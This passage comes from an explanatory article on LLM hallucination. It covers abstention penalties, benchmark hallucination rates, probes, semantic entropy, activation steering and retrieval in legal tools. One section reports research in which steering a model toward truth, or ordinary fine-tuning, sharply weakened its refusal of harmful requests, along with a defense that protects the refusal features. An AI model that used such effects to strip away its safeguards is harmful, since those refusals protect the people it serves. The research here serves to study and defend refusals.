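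The penalty can also be too high. On logic puzzles in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth, a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, gave wrong answers about 15% of the time without a penalty and less than 2% of the time with penalties of 1 to 5. With a penalty of 20, it abstained on everything. With a penalty of 10, the model at one point in training declined 97% of the easier puzzles, but it later declined only about 10% of them while still declining more than 95% of the hard ones. That recovery suggests that the model had not lost the ability to solve the puzzles and was learning which ones to decline.

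It would be simpler to state the penalty in the prompt. Mohamadi and colleagues tried this on 11 leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, with penalties of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. With a penalty of 100, a model that gets 90% right and 10% wrong averages 0.9 − 10 = −9.1 points per question, while always abstaining would score zero. These models are now more than a year old, but the result suggests that writing confidence targets into benchmarks would have little effect until developers trained models on such targets.

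Mohamadi and colleagues also trained one model to adjust to the penalty stated in the prompt. It became only slightly more cautious as the penalty rose, and it did worse than models trained for a single penalty. A hospital that rents a general-purpose model therefore can't rely on a sentence in the prompt to make the model as careful as the hospital needs.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) supports the same general conclusion. Adjusting the reward for abstention directly controlled the trade-off, and moderate rewards cut wrong answers without a severe loss of correct ones, especially in larger models.

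When a model abstains, the question can also be passed to another model. Mohamadi and colleagues gave each question first to the most cautious model and, after each abstention, to a less cautious one. On MATH, this chain answered 90.0% of questions correctly, with an average of 1.58 attempts per question. But the last model in the chain almost never abstains, so most of the other 10% probably got wrong answers. The chain therefore increases accuracy but loses most of the protection against wrong answers that abstaining provides. Where errors are dangerous, the declined questions should go to a person.

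### How far recent models have moved

Commercial developers rarely publish experiments as clean as these, but AA-Omniscience, a test of hard factual questions by Jackson and colleagues, gives a rough picture of their progress. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer.

*Bigger models are not the way*, a June 2026 blog post on arrowtsx.dev, listed rates of 28% for GLM-5.2, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8, 48% for Claude Fable 5, 86% for GPT-5.5 and 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The post attributes the high rates to model size. Its own figures make that doubtful, because it calls Fable 5 one of the biggest models in the world, yet Fable 5's rate was about half that of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

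By November the lowest figures were far below these. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that the model's 4.2% was the lowest rate of any model that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. Artificial Analysis' official results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, confirms a rate of 4% for the model's medium reasoning setting. According to the page, in October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' overall scores, so a drop from 94% to 4% does not measure progress on one test.

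Voss writes that the model hallucinates 4.2% of the time, but that is a share of only the questions it didn't answer correctly. If it answered at least 45% of all questions correctly, it gave at most 2.3 wrong answers per 100 questions (4.2% of the remaining 55). The table compares it with two other models. The last column and the rate for Claude Fable 5.2 were calculated.

| Model | Version of the test | Correct | Wrong, of questions not answered correctly | Wrong, of all questions |
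|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Earlier | 57% | 86% | about 37% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | v1.1 | 79% | about 57% | about 12% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1 | at least 45% | 4.2% | at most 2.3% |

The GPT-5.5 row assumes that the accuracy from Artificial Analysis and the hallucination rate from the blog post describe the same setting. Fable 5.2's figures follow from its net score of 67, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Because of rounding, its hallucination rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

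Fable 5.2 therefore had the best net score and the highest accuracy on the test, but also a hallucination rate that looks alarming by itself, because it knew most of the answers and often guessed at the rest. The net score penalizes a wrong answer as much as it rewards a right one. If a wrong answer counted more than about 3.5 times as much as a right one, Gemini 4 Carbon would score higher, despite getting only 45% right.

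A model that knows little can also have a very low hallucination rate. LFM3-1.7B, which is small enough to run on a phone, scored 8%. The even smaller MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate of any model on an earlier version of the test, at 1%, according to Artificial Analysis.

OpenAI's figures for GPT-6.1 Terra, a fast model it released on October 26, 2026, are harder to interpret. Blake (2026), in *Enterprise AI Hallucinations Now Have Layered Controls*, reports that factual errors fell from 53.6% to 16.7% on OpenAI's own tests, with the model at low reasoning effort. The earlier figure is presumably for GPT-5.6 Terra, the predecessor OpenAI uses for comparison in *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra*. Blake concludes that the new model fails in one response out of six, but doesn't say what the percentages are measured over or what share of questions the model declined. If the rate counts individual claims,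 more than one response in six could contain an error.

The measured error rate also depends on the test questions. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for Terra, has a section on cases that users flagged. If the 53.6% comes from a set like that, it would greatly overstate how often the older model was wrong in ordinary use, because people flag failures.

OpenAI's reporting on the related model GPT-6 Astra gives some reason for caution. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that the company changed Astra's hallucination figure between versions of its launch post. A spokesperson said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points from run to run. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, examined the description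 of OpenAI's internal hallucination test and found that it did not even give the number of questions. A fall of 37 points is far too large to be run-to-run variation, so Terra has very probably improved, but it is unclear how much of the improvement users will notice.

### More knowledge or more abstention?

Training can turn wrong answers into right answers or into abstentions, which differ in value to a user. In Wei and colleagues' experiment without documents, Llama gave fewer wrong answers only because it abstained more. Its wrong answers fell by 32.6 points, its abstentions rose by 33.7, and its correct answers fell by about one.

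When the model was given documents, part of the improvement came from more correct answers. On CRAG, wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4% and correct ones rose from 48.8% to 56.6%, a rise about a third the size of the fall. Training seems to have made the model better at using what it read. Because the documents supplied the facts, this is weak evidence that training stored more facts in the model's weights.

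On MATH, even the mildest penalty slightly reduced the number of correct answers. This is to be expected, because rewarding abstention gives the model no new information.

In commercial models, by contrast, fewer wrong answers have corresponded mostly to more correct answers rather than more abstention. When AA-Omniscience appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models gave more right answers than wrong ones, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The leader, Gemini 3 Pro, had a net score of 13. Its accuracy was 56% in a later listing by Artificial Analysis, so it must have answered roughly 43% wrongly and declined almost nothing. Fable 5.2 answers 79% correctly and about 12% wrongly. Its wrong-answer rate is 31 points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's, with about 23 points corresponding to more correct answers and only about 8 to more abstention.

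The split is approximate because the comparison involves two developers and two versions of the test. Removing easy questions should have lowered the newer model's score, which makes its gain in knowledge more convincing. Memorized test questions are unlikely to explain the gain, because across 86 models, scores on published and unpublished questions differed by only 0.2 points on average.

Training against hallucination may have contributed little to the extra knowledge. When the test launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) suggested that Grok 4, which reportedly has 3 trillion weights, might have had the highest accuracy because of its size and the amount of computation used to pretrain it. Larger models can store more facts, and post-training can then teach them which questions not to answer. Gemini 4 Carbon shows that a model can learn very well when to abstain and still answer a large share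 of hard questions.

### A side effect on refusals

Changes that make a model more truthful may also make it less likely to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for malware. Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, found this mainly by altering activations, not by rewarding abstention, which means declining to answer for lack of knowledge.

They first trained a small add-on to Llama-3-8B on wrong answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They used the add-on to find a direction in the model's activations that led toward false answers. They then pushed the activations the opposite way and measured how often the model complied with harmful requests from two collections, AdvBench and StrongReject.

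| Strength of the push toward truth | Correct on TruthfulQA | Complied, AdvBench | Complied, StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

Raising the model's truthfulness by about 12 points also eliminated most of its refusals. Two existing methods for steering a model toward truth had a similar side effect.

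To find the cause, Mahmoud and colleagues switched off the model's attention heads, the separate units of its attention mechanism, one at a time. For each head they computed

C = (drop in log-probability of the wrong answer) − (drop in log-probability of the right answer).

A positive C means the head supports the wrong answer. The same calculation with refusals and harmful replies identified the heads that support refusal, and many heads were in both groups. The push toward truth weakened these shared heads, which would explain the lost refusals.

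As a test, Mahmoud and colleagues disabled the 20 most important shared heads, and the model complied with more harmful requests. This is weaker support than it seems, because they had selected those heads partly for supporting refusal. Disabling them should therefore weaken refusal whether or not they also contribute to hallucination.

Ordinary fine-tuning had a similar but much smaller effect. After training on harmless commonsense questions, Llama-3-8B complied with 9.2% of the AdvBench prompts, up from 0.8%. With LoRA, a common method that trains only a small set of added weights, it complied with 2.9%. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute these increases to the same shared heads and propose a way to protect refusal during fine-tuning.

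1. They train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, of which only a few are active at once. A single attention head can mix several kinds of information, and the autoencoder helps separate them.
2. They run harmful prompts with refusals, and commonsense questions with wrong answers, through the model. They keep the features that matter for refusal but not for hallucination.
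3. At every training step they remove the part of the weight update that would alter those features. If g is the planned update and Π(g) is its projection onto the refusal features, the model receives g − Π(g).

With this method, the fine-tuned model complied with 0.6% of the AdvBench prompts and none of the StrongReject prompts, slightly fewer than before fine-tuning. It averaged 75.1% on seven reasoning and language tasks, compared with 76.4% for LoRA. The choice of features matters, since protecting randomly chosen ones left compliance on AdvBench at 3.1%.

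Mahmoud and colleagues also report a gain of 19 points in task accuracy over full fine-tuning, but that figure depends on a full fine-tuning average of 56.15%, which does not match the scores in the same row. Those scores average 68.7%, so the gain is about six points.

The remedy improved truthfulness much less than it improved refusal. Llama's score on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA rose only from 34.8% to 36.5%. Qwen2.5-7B had little damage to repair, since LoRA training had raised its compliance on AdvBench only from 0.2% to 0.6%.

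The fine-tuning data contained commonsense questions, so the experiments do not show whether rewarding abstention would weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests. It could even strengthen refusal, because it rewards the model for declining to answer. A developer can check by running the same harmful prompts before and after the training.

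## Reading and steering the model's internal signals

A developer can also leave the weights unchanged and read the model's activations for signs that an answer is wrong, or alter them to change the answer. Reading them helps only if they differ when the model lacks a fact. In their third premise, Ackermann and Emanuilov deny that they do, apart from a weak signal that true but unusual statements also produce.

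### Training a probe to find errors

Gurnee and Tegmark's probes predicted years of death from a model's activations, and a probe can also predict whether a statement is false. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues built a probe that scores each token as the model writes it (*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, 2025).

1. They asked a model for long, detailed answers about famous people, court cases, scientific topics and published research.
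2. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each name, date and citation in the answers and labelled it as supported or unsupported.
3. They recorded the activations hᵢ at each token i, from a layer near the end of the model. They then fitted weights w and a constant b so that pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b) is high for tokens in unsupported items. The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1.
4. They scored each name or date by its highest-scoring token, because in a phrase such as "born in 2002" only the last digits may be wrong.

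Researchers usually report a detector's AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen wrong item a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On the open model Llama-3.3-70B, the probe reached 0.87. Training a small set of added weights along with the probe raised this to 0.90 but slightly changed the model. AUROC does not determine the score at which a detector should flag a statement. A lower threshold catches more errors but also flags more correct statements.

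The labels are imperfect too. When Obeso and colleagues inserted 904 errors into Wikipedia passages, the labelling procedure caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items. Some of the probe's apparent mistakes may therefore be errors in the labels, and the probe may have learned to reproduce other labelling errors.

### How probes do on new material

Other probes have scored higher. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) reached 0.952 with a linear classifier on three models of about 7 billion weights. Nearly all the signal lay in one direction of the activations, and detection fell to chance when they removed that direction. But they used controlled pairs of examples, which differ from the mixed text a real user sees. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), probes scored at least 0.997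 on the question set HaluEval-QA and 0.904 to 0.925 on the harder TruthfulQA.

A probe can get a high score without detecting errors. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, showed how this happens on RAGTruth, a collection of answers based on supplied documents. On data-to-text tasks, which turn structured data into prose, 86% of LLaMA-2 7B's answers contained a hallucination, compared with about half on other tasks. A probe can recognise data-to-text prompts perfectly from the activations because their format is distinctive. A rule that flagged every data-to-text answer and nothing else scored 0.71, while published detectors scored between 0.70 and 0.75.

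Their own linear probe scored 0.80 on RAGTruth overall but only 0.64 to 0.69 within each type of task. On questions from a different collection, SQuAD, it scored 0.51, about the same as guessing. These tests covered detecting unfaithful statements, and a probe for factual errors may transfer better.

There is some evidence that hallucination probes work beyond the kind of text they were trained on. Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained on long answers also worked on short trivia questions and detected wrong answers to maths problems, but training on short answers was not enough for long ones. Varied training data probably helps. They also report that a probe on one model can detect hallucinations in text that another model wrote. This is useful in practice, but it means that the probe must respond to the text itself, or to what the model reading it has learned about the subject,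 as well as any uncertainty of the model that wrote it.

All of these probes read open models with at most 70 billion weights, so their scores may not hold for the leading models of 2026.

### Disagreement among repeated answers

Another way to find missing knowledge is to ask a model the same question several times. A model that doesn't know a birthday tends to give a different date each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed a way to measure this variation in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*.

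1. The model answers the question ten times, with random draws.
2. A language model compares the answers. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other, so "Portugal" and "Fado comes from Portugal" count as one meaning.
3. In the simplest version, pₖ is the share of answers in group k, and the semantic entropy is

S = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …).

The answer counts below are invented to show the calculation.

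| Question | Ten answers, grouped by meaning | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Which country's national music is fado? | 10 say Portugal, in different words | 0 |
| What does the cancer drug sotorasib target? | 6 say KRAS G12C (correct), 4 say KRAS G12D | 0.67 |
| When is Adam Kalai's birthday? | 10 different dates | 2.30 |

Averaged over 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy, which treats every new wording as a new answer. The method needs no labelled errors, and this version needs no access to the model's activations, so a hospital that rents a model can use it. It does require generating ten answers to every question and comparing them. For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues split the text into claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and asked the model those questions.

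If a model gives the same false date ten times, its answers have a semantic entropy of zero, so the method misses errors learned from common misconceptions. The method can also group answers incorrectly. In one case it counted "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different meanings and flagged a correct answer.

The probability the model assigned to the tokens it generated takes even less compute to measure. *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) compared this measure with probes on 500 trivia questions and seven models. Token probability beat the probe on the five largest models, which had between 410 million and 7 billion weights. The table shows how much the ranking of methods depends on the test.

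| Study and test | AUROC of probe | AUROC of output-based measure |
|---|---|---|
| Obeso and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B, long answers | 0.87 | 0.71 (semantic entropy) |
| Farquhar and colleagues, average of 30 combinations | 0.69 | 0.79 (semantic entropy) |
| Roy and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, trivia | 0.67 | 0.75 (token probabilities) |
| Roy and colleagues, Pythia-6.9B, trivia | 0.66 | 0.76 (token probabilities) |

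The winning probe had by far the most detailed training labels, and semantic entropy is awkward to apply to long answers because each contains many claims. Probes can also give a warning before the model has written anything, an advantage these scores don't measure. But at that point the probe on Qwen2.5-7B scored only 0.63.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Probes and entropy show that errors correlate with measurable signals, but not that the model uses those signals. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found one that it does use. They asked two Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders to look for features in the model's activations that respond only to known names or only to unknown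 ones.

They found such features, mostly in the middle layers, and the best ones worked for all four kinds of name. One feature was active on "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men". Another was active on the made-up player "Wilson Brown", on "20 Angry Men" and even on the misspelling "Michael Joordan". Similar features turned up in Llama 3.1 8B.

Ferrando and colleagues then changed the activations by adding a multiple of a feature's direction d:

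new activation = old activation + αd.

Strengthening the "unknown" feature in the smaller Gemma model made it decline nearly all of 100 questions about unfamiliar names, and also decline to answer about a famous player. Strengthening the "known" feature made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, though it had previously answered that it could not identify him. The effects were weaker in the larger models.

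These pushes were about twice as large as the activations themselves, so the features may not have the same effect in ordinary use. In a more convincing test, Ferrando and colleagues altered the weights so that no part of the model could write in the "unknown" direction, and the model then declined far fewer questions about unfamiliar names. They also found part of the mechanism. Later attention heads normally attend to a name to retrieve facts about it, and the "unknown" feature reduces that attention.

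This is strong evidence against the premise that nothing inside the model corresponds to ignorance. The autoencoders came from the base model, so pretraining produced the features before anyone taught the model to say "I don't know". Fine-tuning seems to have connected those features to refusal. Ackermann and Emanuilov therefore cannot dismiss the signal as something added after pretraining.

The premise does hold in a weaker form, since nothing inside the model reliably marks ignorance. A model can recognize a name without knowing the fact it is asked for. It may have read a great deal about a physicist, for example, but never seen the physicist's birthday. Ferrando and colleagues separately looked for features that distinguish right answers from wrong ones when the model does answer. The best one in an earlier Gemma model, which is also active on phrases such as "remains under investigation",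 had an AUROC of 0.73. This is well above chance, but a filter based on that feature would miss many errors.

### Pushing activations toward the truth

If one direction in a model's activations separates right answers from wrong ones, shifting the activations along it might correct the wrong ones. Roy and colleagues tried this on all seven of their models. They subtracted the average activation for right answers from the average for wrong ones, then added multiples of the difference just before the model began its answer. They tested three strengths each way, and no wrong answer became right in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength.

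A push in a general direction doesn't supply specific facts such as birthdays, so it can correct an answer only if the model already holds the right one. The test also counted only corrections, so a push that turned a wrong answer into "I don't know" would not have counted. Even so, it is surprising that there were exactly zero corrections, because a random disturbance should occasionally turn a wrong answer into a right one. The push, applied once at a single layer, may have been too weak to matter or so strong that it ruined the answers. Two methods from 2026 use more elaborate changes.

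### ARREST

Dasgupta, Basu and colleagues (2026) propose in *ARREST* that false and harmful answers have the same cause, which they call representational misalignment, meaning that the model's activations have drifted from where they would be in a model that behaves well. An added network can move them back, using about 33 million weights, compared with at least 7 billion in the models it corrects.

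1. For each training question, they record the model's activations twice, once with the question alone and once with the correct answer in the prompt. The activations with the answer are the target. For safety, the target comes from a version of the model that has had safety training.
2. They train a probe at every layer to tell ordinary activations from target ones, and choose the layer where it does best.
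3. They train two small networks against each other. The generator changes ordinary activations to look like target ones, and the discriminator tries to tell the difference. A second term in the generator's training loss, L = L_adv + λ · L_MSE, keeps each changed activation close to its own target.
4. When the model answers a new question, the generator changes the activations at the chosen layer. The model's own weights stay the same.

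The table shows the share of correct answers without and with the added network.

| Model | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | CoQA | TyDiQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 13.8% → 47.0% | 12.6% → 46.7% | 15.1% → 21.6% | 3.5% → 17.8% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 21.0% → 26.9% | 10.1% → 49.2% | 13.3% → 19.7% | 10.5% → 22.4% |
| Vicuna-7B | 24.1% → 40.4% | 15.0% → 35.6% | 14.4% → 28.3% | 16.4% → 42.9% |

The gains are large, but the starting scores look too low. LLaMA-3.1-8B reportedly answers only 10% of TriviaQA questions correctly, while the older Pythia-6.9B got 44% in Roy and colleagues' test. The prompts and grading differed, and Dasgupta and colleagues used an automatic measure of similarity to a reference answer, so part of the gain may come from the model answering in the expected form. ARREST's advantage over existing methods is smaller than its gain over the unmodified model. On LLaMA-2-7B, the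 best competing method came within 1.6 points of it on every test. On TruthfulQA with LLaMA-3.1-8B, two methods that only prompt the model to review its answer did slightly better than ARREST.

ARREST made models without safety training safer, but usually not as safe as ordinary safety training did. LLaMA-2-7B complied with 84% of the harmful requests in AdvBench. With the best version of ARREST it complied with 46%, and the safety-trained chat version complied with 0.2%. ARREST did better than the chat version in only one of 16 comparisons.

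Dasgupta and colleagues object that this measure looks for stock refusal phrases, so it counts a refusal in other words as compliance. They have a point. The measure counted 46% of ARREST's replies as compliance, but a second model judged 80% of the replies to the same requests to be polite, explained refusals, so many replies must have been counted as both. Even so, up to 20% of requests may have received a harmful answer.

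The experiments don't establish a common cause, because Dasgupta and colleagues train one network for facts and another for safety. A single network that improved both would be better evidence. Mahmoud and colleagues found that pushing a model toward truth weakened its refusals. This suggests that truthfulness and refusal share some mechanisms, but that correcting one can damage the other.

### Adaptive Activation Cancellation

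Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues (2026) apply the idea behind noise cancellation to language models in *Adaptive Activation Cancellation for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Language Models*. They treat internal activity associated with hallucination as interference and subtract it while the model writes.

1. They run labelled true and false examples from TruthfulQA through the model and train a probe at every layer. In LLaMA 3-8B the best probe, near the middle of the model, had an AUROC of 0.90.
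2. They select the 50 activations that count most toward a verdict of "hallucinated".
3. For each of the 50, they find the level b that it stays below in 80% of the true examples.
4. At every step of writing, the probe estimates the probability c that the model is hallucinating. If c is above 0.45, the software reduces each selected activation h that exceeds its normal level:

new h = h − 0.9 · c · (h − b).

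If the normal level is 1, the current activation is 2 and c is 0.8, the new value is 2 − 0.72 = 1.28.

The effect on answers was small. On 100 multiple-choice questions, LLaMA 3-8B went from 29 correct to 33, a difference that could easily be luck. Phi-3-mini and the tiny OPT-125M each got one fewer right. DoLa, an older method that compares the predictions of late and early layers, raised LLaMA 3-8B's score by eight.

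Yocam and colleagues also report that "downstream accuracy" improved on all three models. It measures how well a classifier sorts 150 held-out examples into true and false, not how often the model answers correctly. For the two larger models, the improvement was one more correctly sorted example.

The method did not reduce the model's general ability in two tests. The model's fit to ordinary Wikipedia text was unchanged to four significant figures, and its score on 100 general knowledge and reasoning questions did not fall. The unchanged Wikipedia result suggests that the probe's estimate rarely or never crossed the threshold on that text. If so, that test provides little evidence about how much damage the method does when it acts. The probes worked less well on a second benchmark, especially in the larger models, so some of the 50 activations may be specific to TruthfulQA.

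### Expressing doubt without withholding the answer

When the signal of a model's ignorance is imperfect, a model that abstains based on it also withholds correct answers. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (May 2026), Yona, Geva and Matias argued that this is the main reason hallucination persists. They distinguish calibration from discrimination. A model that reports 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

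Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that answers 75 of 100 questions correctly and 25 wrongly, with an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its error rate from 25% to 5%, the model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. If both error rates are shares of all questions, as seems likely, it would still give about 36 right answers and 5 wrong ones, so about 12% of its remaining answers would be wrong. With an AUROC of 0.85, the loss falls to about 28% of correct answers, and it drops below 5% only at 0.95 or higher. They put published results for realistic factual questions between 0.70 and 0.85. Some probes score higher, but on controlled pairs or when trained and tested on the same collection, so their scores do not contradict that range.

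Training may reduce the number of correct answers lost when a model abstains. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, rewarding abstention removed a far larger share of Llama's wrong answers than of its right ones. Gemini 4 Carbon's very low error rate is also encouraging, but nobody has reported how many of its declined questions it would have answered correctly.

Yona and colleagues suggest that the model should give its uncertain answer and say how uncertain it is. They call this faithful uncertainty and treat it as part of metacognition, the ability to recognise one's own uncertainty and act on it. The model's wording should match how likely it is to contradict itself if asked again, which is close to what semantic entropy measures. Suppose a model is 60% confident in each of 100 answers, and 60 of them are correct. Abstaining would lose those 60. Giving all 100 with a suitable warning keeps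 them, and the 40 errors are no longer hallucinations because the model doesn't present them as reliable.

This goal is more achievable than removing every error because the model only has to report its own state correctly, not be right about the world. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that it has two weaknesses. A model that is confidently wrong will still sound confident, and only more knowledge can fix that. A model may also learn to hedge whenever a rare name appears, without using any internal signal. Current models are poor at expressing their uncertainty, and post-training tends to make them overconfident.

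One reply to the objection that users prefer decisive answers is that a warning can apply to a single date or line of code. That is reasonable for someone who has time to check. But a nurse who acts on a wrong dose harms the patient whether or not the answer was hedged, so in such cases an uncertain answer should be checked by a person or against a reference source before the user sees it.

The same signal could determine when a model looks something up. Yona and colleagues point out that a model without this signal may search for facts it already has, rely on memory when it should search, or accept a poor document over its own correct answer.

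## Giving the model documents to answer from

Retrieval lets a model read a fact, such as an obscure birthday, in its input instead of recalling it from its weights. This works very well for short questions with one clear answer. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites an accuracy of 95.1% on SimpleQA for GPT-5-thinking with web search. The smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% on SimpleQA without search. About 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty, so there is little room left to improve on that 95.1%.

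Lawyers and doctors usually need longer answers, drawn from several documents, with a source for each statement. Retrieval is much less reliable there.

### From a question to a cited answer

A typical system works in four steps.

1. Software turns the question into a search. It can search for keywords, or convert the question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. It ranks the stored passages. If q is the embedding of the question and d that of a passage, a common score is their cosine similarity, (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖), which is highest when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction.
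3. It copies the best few passages into the model's input, next to the question.
4. The model writes an answer and cites the passages.

The passages change the probability of each next token, but so does what the model learned in training, and nothing guarantees that the passages will have the greater effect.

Each step can introduce an error. If the search finds nothing that answers the question, the model should say so, but its input still contains text on the right subject, and it may pick the wrong item from it. *Calling the AI bluff*, a September 2026 test by Earn Honest Dollar, a marketplace for AI services, used pairs of web pages that differed in one row. One page showed the value the model had to extract, and the other left it out. Both contained a decoy, such as an old price or the name of a fact-checker rather than the author.

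When the value was missing, the 16 models made one up in 70.7% of cases. A prompt telling them to return "null" for missing values and not to guess cut this to 20.2%. Gemini 3.8 Flash went from 14 invented values on 36 pages to one, but Solar Pro 4 only went from 35 to 19. Each model had a single run. The scores cover only pages with a missing value, so they don't show whether the instruction also made models overlook values that were there.

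Some models handle this problem better, even in long documents. Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench*, updated in August 2026, tested models with questions about figures that the document did not contain. Claude Fable 5, working as an agent, scored 100% for not inventing evidence, GPT-5.5 scored 98.1% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 81.4%.

The ranking step can also favour a wrong or outdated source. Cosine similarity measures how close two texts are in topic, so a superseded rule can score as high as the rule that replaced it. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) describes an answer from Lexis+ AI, a legal research tool, that relied on the "undue burden" standard for abortion laws from the *Casey* decision, which the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The search may have ranked the old case too highly, or the model may have followed its training data, which contain decades of text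 applying *Casey*.

Magesh and colleagues note that the right legal source also depends on the place, the date and any special conditions. Even if the search finds a narrow exception that applies, the model may follow the general rule instead because its training data included far more about that rule.

A model can misread a source even when it has the right one. In an example from Fan and colleagues, a model says that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cites the paper that introduced the test. The paper exists, but SimpleQA only uses questions whose answers do not change over time. One part of a Google benchmark supplies the document, so a failed search cannot cause the errors. According to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, GPT-5 scored 69.6% on it, Gemini 3 Pro 69.0% and Claude 4.5 Opus 62.1%. Some lost points may not be false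 statements, and stronger models have since appeared, but a perfect search would not have made these models reliable.

Finally, the model can cite a real source for a claim that the source does not support. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research generated a statement that a paragraph of the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure made certain deadlines "jurisdictional", meaning that a court has no power to hear a late case. Magesh and colleagues found no such paragraph in the rules. A lawyer who checked only that the rules exist would have missed the error.

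### The Stanford test of legal research tools

In 2023 and 2024, the large legal publishers advertised retrieval as a cure for hallucination. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval reduced hallucinations in Westlaw's tool "to nearly zero". The LexisNexis promise covers only linked citations, and a link can lead to a real case that doesn't say what the answer claims.

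Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, tested these products in 2024. They wrote more than 200 legal questions and preregistered them, publicly fixing the list before the test so that they could not later drop inconvenient questions. They put the questions to Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI and, for comparison, GPT-4. People reviewed the answers by hand. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained incorrect information or falsely said that a source supported a statement. It counted as incomplete if the tool refused, did not address the question or gave no proper citation for its factual claims.

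The three legal tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of all questions, less often than GPT-4. Some figures in the table are approximations based on the results that Magesh and colleagues describe.

| Tool | Accurate | Hallucinated | Incomplete | Hallucinated, of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | about 17% | about 18% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | about 33% | about 25% | about 44% |
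| Ask Practical Law AI | less than 23% | about 17% | more than 60% | more than 40% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about the same share of all questions. But a complete answer from Ask Practical Law AI was about twice as likely to contain a hallucination as one from Lexis+ AI, because Ask Practical Law AI so often gave no usable answer.

False premises in a question could also lead to errors. Magesh and colleagues questioned Ask Practical Law AI about Justice Ginsburg's supposed dissent from the decision legalising same-sex marriage, although she had joined the majority. The tool did not correct the mistake and added further false information about the case. They ran this question and the one about *Casey* before they finalised their question set, so neither counts towards the percentages.

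These figures are out of date. Vaquill, a competitor, reports that LexisNexis replaced Lexis+ AI with Lexis+ with Protégé in February 2026, and that Thomson Reuters now sells CoCounsel Legal, which does research in several steps. The current products use much stronger models, so the old rates probably overstate how often they make errors.

Newer tests don't show by how much. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI published a comparison of four AI tools on 200 US legal research questions. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* lists them as Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT. All four scored higher than a group of human lawyers, according to *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds*, but they struggled with questions that involved several jurisdictions or asked for particular citations. The lawyers' scores are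 useful because an error rate alone does not show whether a tool does worse than the person it assists. But accuracy made up only half of the score, so the score cannot be converted into a hallucination rate.

The largest vendors were also missing. LawNext (2025) reports that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not opt in. A third company, vLex, agreed to take part but withdrew before publication, saying the test was not designed for enterprise tools. LexisNexis had also withdrawn from Vals AI's first study that February. In a statement quoted in Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025), it said a product upgrade had made the analysis out of date. When vendors can withdraw this late, the published results may over-represent the tools that did well.

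### HalluHard

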